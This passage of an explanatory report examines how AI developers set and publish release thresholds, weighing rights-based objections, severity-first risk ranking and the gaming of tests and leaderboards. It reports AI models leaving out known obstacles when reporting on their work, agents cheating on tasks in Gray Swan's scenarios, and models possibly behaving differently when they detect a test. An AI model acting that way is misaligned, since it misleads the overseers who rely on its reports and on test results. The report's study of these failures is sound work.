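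GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to OpenAI's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Outsiders can compare the two released models, but they can't check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard in the seven weeks between.

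Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so this case is real evidence that internal tests can stop a planned launch. It is much weaker evidence that tests for social harms can do the same, because nobody has reported that a major developer shelved a model for being biased or making users dependent on it.

### Outside measurements without a pass mark

Outsiders can supply some of the missing figures. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

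| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan sets no pass mark. A business that set one at 5 per cent would accept the first two models, and at 1 per cent only the first. It should check the individual scenarios before relying on either limit, because a model that cheated in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent, yet would be a bad choice for anyone whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan has also worked with OpenAI on testing its models, which is relevant because an OpenAI model came first. Even so, a difference between 1 per cent and 50 per cent is far too large to be explained by chance or slightly generous scoring.

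Testing before release can lead a company to change its product. OpenAI gave SecureBio, which studies biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before launch. With the run-time filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The versions with full safeguards had refused all along. OpenAI chose to make this change after seeing the result, and could have chosen to do nothing.

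### Discretion and published limits

Companies have a serious case for keeping this discretion where the danger is a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and assign a probability to each. No one has such a list for a general-purpose model, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best methods for estimating its risks. A company that published a 1 in 10,000 limit on the yearly chance of a disaster would have no reliable way to show that it had met the limit.

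Competition gives them another reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that a fixed threshold could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created the danger. Society might gain little if only the careful company stopped. But this is the marginal-risk reasoning described earlier, which lets the least careful company lower the standard for the rest.

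California law also gives large developers a reason to be vague. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but the developer decides how specific the framework is. A lawyer would sensibly advise the developer to write "may consider" instead of "will".

Critics reply that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may suit a company still learning to manage risk. But they consider these frameworks poor tools for outsiders who want to hold the company to account, although regulators increasingly use them for that purpose.

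For social harms, the critics have the better argument. Jackson and colleagues limited their study to catastrophic misuse and loss of control and left out bias, where the difficulty is much smaller. OpenAI can count how often its model mishandles a conversation about suicide without a theory of rare disasters. It already has the conversations, the clinicians, the scoring rules and the results for two versions of the model, but it has not published the score at which it would refuse to release the next version.

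A company that fears revealing too much could share its limits with an independent auditor before testing starts. Stelling and colleagues point out that audits can provide accountability even without firm public promises. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-6.1 Astra, the auditor could now confirm whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same limits.

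## Two objections to numerical limits: rights and gaming

Companies that keep their limits private and critics who want them published both assume that a numerical limit is worth having. Some human rights lawyers disagree, because they think a tolerated rate of harm is incompatible with the idea of a right. Others object that, in practice, people who have to meet a number soon find ways to meet it without achieving its purpose.

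### The argument from rights

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A fundamental right protects each person separately, so a company cannot make up for violating one person's right by respecting everyone else's.
2. A threshold above zero accepts some violations.
3. A threshold therefore permits what a right forbids.

Suppose a bank's guardrail lets its chatbot turn away up to 1 in 1,000 loan applicants because of their ethnicity. The applicant it turns away has the same right to equal treatment as the other 999, and the low rate doesn't justify rejecting her. She may not have to show that she lost money. COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach* reports that the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt reminded readers that the EU's Court of Justice looks for a violation, which a claimant can establish without proving harm.

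Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, make the philosophical case for the rights objection. They discuss the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also requires organisations to assess "risks" to people's rights. In their example of an ordinary risk assessment, a water treatment is toxic to fish. A 20 per cent risk in a lake of 100 fish means an expected loss of 20 fish, and it doesn't matter which ones. Rights, by contrast, are "critical moral boundary markers", and violating one is a serious wrong without further qualification. Yeung and Bygrave accept that reading one private letter differs in magnitude from reading five years of someone's diaries, but they deny that such differences let an assessor simply rank violations from trivial to serious.

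The legal scholar Raphaël Gellert and two colleagues put the worry more cautiously in *A risk to a right?* (van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit, 2016), warning that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both into "something hardly predictable". For example, a manager who sees a violation rate on a chart every month may start to treat that rate as permitted. Gellert does not reject all risk-based regulation. *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation* (Gellert, 2021) compares the GDPR with the draft AI Act and finds the contrasts between their approaches less acute than they first seemed.

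Alessandro Mantelero applies the objection to the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessments, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before they use certain high-risk systems. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), he argues that a high risk to a fundamental right cannot count as "acceptable" unless the law makes a specific exception or a competing interest justifies a necessary and proportionate restriction. He also rejects any index that combines several rights into one score, so a bank could not offset a discriminatory credit-scoring system by protecting its customers' data well.

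But Mantelero still accepts measurement. For each right, he wants assessors to grade likelihood and severity on a scale such as low, medium, high and very high. Likelihood combines the probability of a bad outcome with how exposed the people at risk are to it. Severity combines how grave the interference is with how much effort it would take to reverse. The organisation must then bring a high likelihood down to medium or low. He assumes that risk is never zero, so even under his method a system can go ahead with some chance of violating a right.

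### Accepting a risk and accepting a violation

The second premise is the weak one, because a company can accept a probability of violations without accepting that any of them is permissible. A hospital that posts thousands of letters knows that one will eventually reach the wrong address. That letter will violate a patient's privacy, and she can complain or sue, but nobody concludes that the hospital must stop writing to patients. A threshold can likewise determine whether a company may release a product while leaving open whether someone it harms has a claim.

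This reply doesn't work when the violation is part of the product's normal operation. Yeung and Bygrave give the example of a home assistant that continuously records its owners' conversations to build advertising profiles. In their view it clearly violates fundamental rights and could not lawfully go ahead, so a limit on how often it records people would be irrelevant. They do consider probability in borderline cases, where it is uncertain whether a planned use of data would violate a right, and safeguards should become stricter as the severity and probability of a violation increase.

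Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, reply that the Act already weighs rights against other things, in two steps. Lawmakers first weigh the possible harm to rights against the purpose of the system. They then weigh how much a rule would reduce risk against the burden on companies and regulators, and decide whether to ban the system, regulate it or leave it alone. For example, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons, where the purpose is different even though the intrusion may be just as great.

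Courts also assess how serious a restriction on a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The payment shows that courts can put a number on such a harm, but it did not make the transfer lawful.

A defender of the rights argument could answer that balancing justifies only restrictions that serve a purpose. Searching a suspect's home may help solve a crime, but a chatbot's false accusation against a stranger achieves nothing. The best response is that the company has to justify running the risk of such errors, which it can do if the product is useful and the company has no reasonable way to make fewer of them. This justifies a limit only if the company keeps trying to reduce errors after meeting the limit.

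Refusing to measure rights at all also has a drawback. If engineers received precise limits for physical safety and only general principles for discrimination, they would probably spend most of their time on safety. Marion Ho-Dac argued while the Act was still in draft that technical standards should cover fundamental rights, because infringing those rights is one of the main dangers of high-risk systems (*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

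### Ranking severity before probability

The usual way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them, as in the earlier estimates of expected harm.

Gasiola and colleagues object that a severe harm can look minor in this calculation if it is rare enough. They suggest a "severity-first" method, in which the assessor grades every harm by severity, sets a severity cutoff, and then estimates probability only for the harms above it.

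In this invented example, a city council's chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and three known faults. The council scores severity in points and sets its cutoff at 100.

| Fault | Severity | Probability per conversation | Severity × probability | Rank by multiplying | Rank by severity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 3 | 1 |
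| Tells a disabled person that she has no right to a service she needs | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the wrong opening hours for a library | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 | Below the cutoff |

If the council multiplies, it fixes the error in the library hours first, because that error affects about 100,000 people a month and the leaked address affects one. If it ranks by severity, it starts with the address and doesn't need to estimate the probability of the library error.

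The multiplied ranking also depends heavily on the figure of 10,000 points. If the council had scored the leaked address at more than 100,000, that fault would have come first under both methods, and no evidence can show which score is right. The severity-first method only requires the council to agree that revealing the address is worse than refusing the service, and that both are bad enough to need attention.

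The order of the steps matters. If the council screened by probability first and ignored anything rarer than 1 in a million, it would never consider how bad the address leak was.

Putting severity first can cause its own mistakes. Gasiola and colleagues note that a single social media post may barely affect someone's mental health while thousands of them do real damage. An assessor who grades each post separately would put them all below the cutoff, but she can avoid this by grading a year of use instead. A very severe but almost impossible harm could also use up the whole safety budget, so the assessor still has to consider probability at the second stage.

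Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies this order. The Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places because the intrusion is serious, and its list of high-risk uses contains only areas where the harm could be severe. Probability is considered later, when a provider argues that its own system poses no significant risk. This is good evidence about how the Act classifies systems, but weaker evidence about the thresholds that providers set under Article 9, because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity without putting either first.

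### An economic reading of Article 9

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no test for deciding what is acceptable. On an economic reading, a provider must take every further precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and may then stop. Economists explain the law of negligence in the same way. The final text gives this reading some support, since lawmakers softened the draft's duty to reduce risks and now require providers to identify only "reasonably foreseeable" ones. The Act also aims to support innovation. A stricter rule would make companies spend more on some precautions than they are worth, and might lead companies to abandon useful products.

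This standard is looser than the British ALARP test. If the health company valued preventing one unsafe reply at £20,000, as in the earlier example, ALARP would require it to adopt a safeguard that cost £100,000 for each unsafe reply prevented, but the economic reading would allow it to refuse.

The economic reading can also include a second step, weighing the remaining risk against the product's usefulness. A medical device might then pass with a risk that would be unacceptable in software for a pleasure boat. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this, because its rules for high-risk systems are mostly about preventing harm and contain little about benefits.

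Even supporters of the economic reading do not think that arithmetic can settle every case. Companies often lack the data, and reducing one risk may increase another. For example, checking for discrimination may require more personal data. Rights also have no common unit, so weighing one against another requires value judgements. The suggested solution is a hybrid in which the company measures what it can with several metrics chosen in advance, explains in writing what they leave out, and has its governing body make and document the final decision.

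After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so under a further proposal, courts would ask whether the company decided in good faith and with enough information. This would protect careful companies from being judged unfairly in hindsight. It could also protect a company that made a bad decision but documented it well, which is a serious drawback if the company also chose its own threshold.

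### A false accusation within the limit

Suppose a company's guardrail allows a false accusation of a crime in no more than 1 in 10,000 replies about real people. In one month, its chatbot answers a million questions about real people, and 20 of the replies contain such an accusation. The rate is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the limit. But all 20 replies concern the same headteacher, whom the chatbot confuses with a convicted fraudster of the same name. The chatbot told all 20 people who asked about her that she was a criminal.

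The rights argument accounts for a harm that the guardrail misses. The headteacher has been wronged 20 times, and the accuracy of the other 999,980 replies does not help her. Mantelero's method would help because it measures exposure among the people who could be affected, not across the whole population. For questions about the headteacher, the failure rate is 100 per cent. Ranking harms by severity would also put false accusations ahead of minor errors, but an assessor who then calculated the probability of a false accusation across all replies would still get 1 in 50,000.

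On the economic reading, the company must correct the replies if it can do so cheaply, because she could lose her career. But if the only fix were retraining the model for £2 million, the same reasoning might let the company leave the error in place. Someone who takes rights seriously could not accept that, and would tell the company to stop answering questions about her.

The company can fairly say that no affordable test would have found this error before release, because such a test would have had to check replies about every person users might ask about. A rule that allowed no chance of a false accusation would keep every chatbot that discusses real people off the market.

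Before she complains, the company has accepted a small risk to people it cannot identify, but if it does nothing afterwards, it knowingly repeats a false accusation against one woman. It therefore needs a second rule that does not depend on a rate, such as correcting or blocking any confirmed false accusation within 24 hours. Blocking is a crude remedy, because a filter that refuses every question containing her name also affects other people with that name.

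The rights objection is therefore a good reason for a company not to use a passed test as an excuse, but a much weaker reason to release the chatbot without a limit. Without one, the headteacher would be no better protected, and more people might be in her position.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Yeung and Bygrave cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show how companies can game standards based on outcomes. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, so the cars passed but polluted far more on the road. AI developers also have several ways to pass a test without making their product safer, and language models may behave differently when they detect a test.

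Developers can train a model to the test. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by popularity. Users type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the site. When they raised that share from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a separate test with similar requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks.

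A health company could do the same by training its chatbot on thousands of questions written by the nurses who write the test. The chatbot might learn to recognise an emergency when a nurse describes it but still miss it when a frightened teenager does.

**Reporting only the best result.** The website let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for images. They could not see the private scores, so they could not measure Meta's gain. To see how much a developer could gain, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

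The gap between the identical copies was pure chance. The practice is misleading because, if every score contains some luck, the best of several will on average be too high. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

The same trick would work on a safety limit, much as repeated attempts do. If the health company tests five versions of its chatbot, each with a 19 per cent chance of passing, and reports only the best, its chance of reporting a pass is nearly two in three. With 27 versions, it is more than 99 per cent.

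Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for the ways a company can make its risk look smaller to avoid stricter rules. One way is to define the event narrowly. If a chatbot harms someone in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the company can correctly report a 0.001 per cent probability of harm per conversation, even though the probability of at least one harm over a million conversations a year is almost 100 per cent.

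A company can also game a limit by examining too few conversations. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 100 and the company examines only 100 conversations, it has about a 37 per cent chance of finding no harm, and it could then report a risk of zero. Gasiola and colleagues note that an assessor can guard against this by using the upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. After 100 conversations with no harm, that bound is still about 3 per cent, and it would be higher if the company had examined fewer, so the company would no longer gain by examining less.

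Choosing among metrics has a similar effect. If a hiring product has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent fairness metrics, it has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least one. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company that picks its metric after seeing the results is still much more likely to pass than one that picks it beforehand.

The AI Act leaves considerable room for gaming. A provider can sometimes avoid most of the Act's duties by declaring that a system with a listed sensitive use is not high-risk because it poses no significant danger. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter on the law, argues that the Act delegates critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or means of redress.

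A developer can also meet a limit on harm by refusing more requests of every kind. When Hu, Park and colleagues filtered users' prompts, they cut harmful replies but also roughly halved the share of useful ones. A developer with only a limit on harm could report that result as a success.

Dropping the numbers would not end gaming. Yeung and Bygrave describe a trade-off in which precise rules are clear but let people obey the words while defeating the purpose, and broad principles fit the purpose better but leave people unsure what to do. They worry that the GDPR's vagueness may favour the largest technology companies, which can afford to fight over its meaning in court. A small charity would probably find it easier to challenge a company for missing a published limit than for failing to act "appropriately".

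### Making a test harder to game

Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training on the answers, and writing new questions limits the damage if the old ones leak. Chatbot Arena's users supply new requests every day, but training on earlier requests still raised scores on similar ones. New questions therefore prevent memorisation, but developers can still raise scores by training on old questions unless testers also change who writes the new ones and what kinds of situation they cover.

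Test questions are also hard to keep secret. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives every question a tester sends. Singh and colleagues found that one version of a model collected 5.9 per cent of the site's requests, while three versions running at once collected 19.4 per cent. Private testing can thus give a developer training material as well as extra chances at a good score. A tester can reduce this problem by running the model on independent computers or by forbidding the developer to keep the questions. China's standard requires monthly changes to the question bank, but a company that tests itself also knows the new questions.

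A second limit, on false refusals, makes it harder to pass by refusing everything. China's standard includes one. Such a limit would rule out the filter that halved the share of useful replies. Its value depends on which harmless questions the test uses, because a developer can pass easily if they are all about recipes. They should include requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and questions from people who need help with a sensitive problem.

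To prevent selective reporting, Singh and colleagues recommend that the ranking's organisers publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. For a guardrail, an outside auditor could record the metric, the version and the number of attempts before testing begins. Promises alone may achieve little. In December 2024, after Singh's team had raised its concerns, the organisers promised to show users all models at a consistent rate. Yet the team found that in the first three months of 2025, some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while those of the small company Reka never exceeded 3.3 per cent.

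Much also depends on how hard an inspector looks. New York's state comptroller found far more possible breaches of the city's hiring law than the city had found. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to look hard. It would be better for a regulator to assign auditors, and for the auditors to write or draw the questions themselves.

Monitoring after release is the most direct way to check whether a test still reflects the harm. Suppose the health chatbot passes a secret test with 1 unsafe reply in 1,000. Doctors then review 5,000 randomly chosen conversations about urgent symptoms and find 25 unsafe replies, or 1 in 200. The company may have trained the chatbot to pass the test, or its users may differ from the nurses who wrote the questions. Either way, the product exceeds its limit of 1 in 500, and the company has to act.

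Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, such as the accusation against the headteacher. They are a poor guide to how common a harm is, since many people never learn that an AI system affected them. A company that investigates carefully will also report more incidents than one that ignores its users, so ranking companies by the number of reports would reward the careless one. Requiring every company to review a random sample of the same size would make their figures easier to compare. Penalizing companies more for hiding an incident than for reporting one would give them a reason to keep looking.
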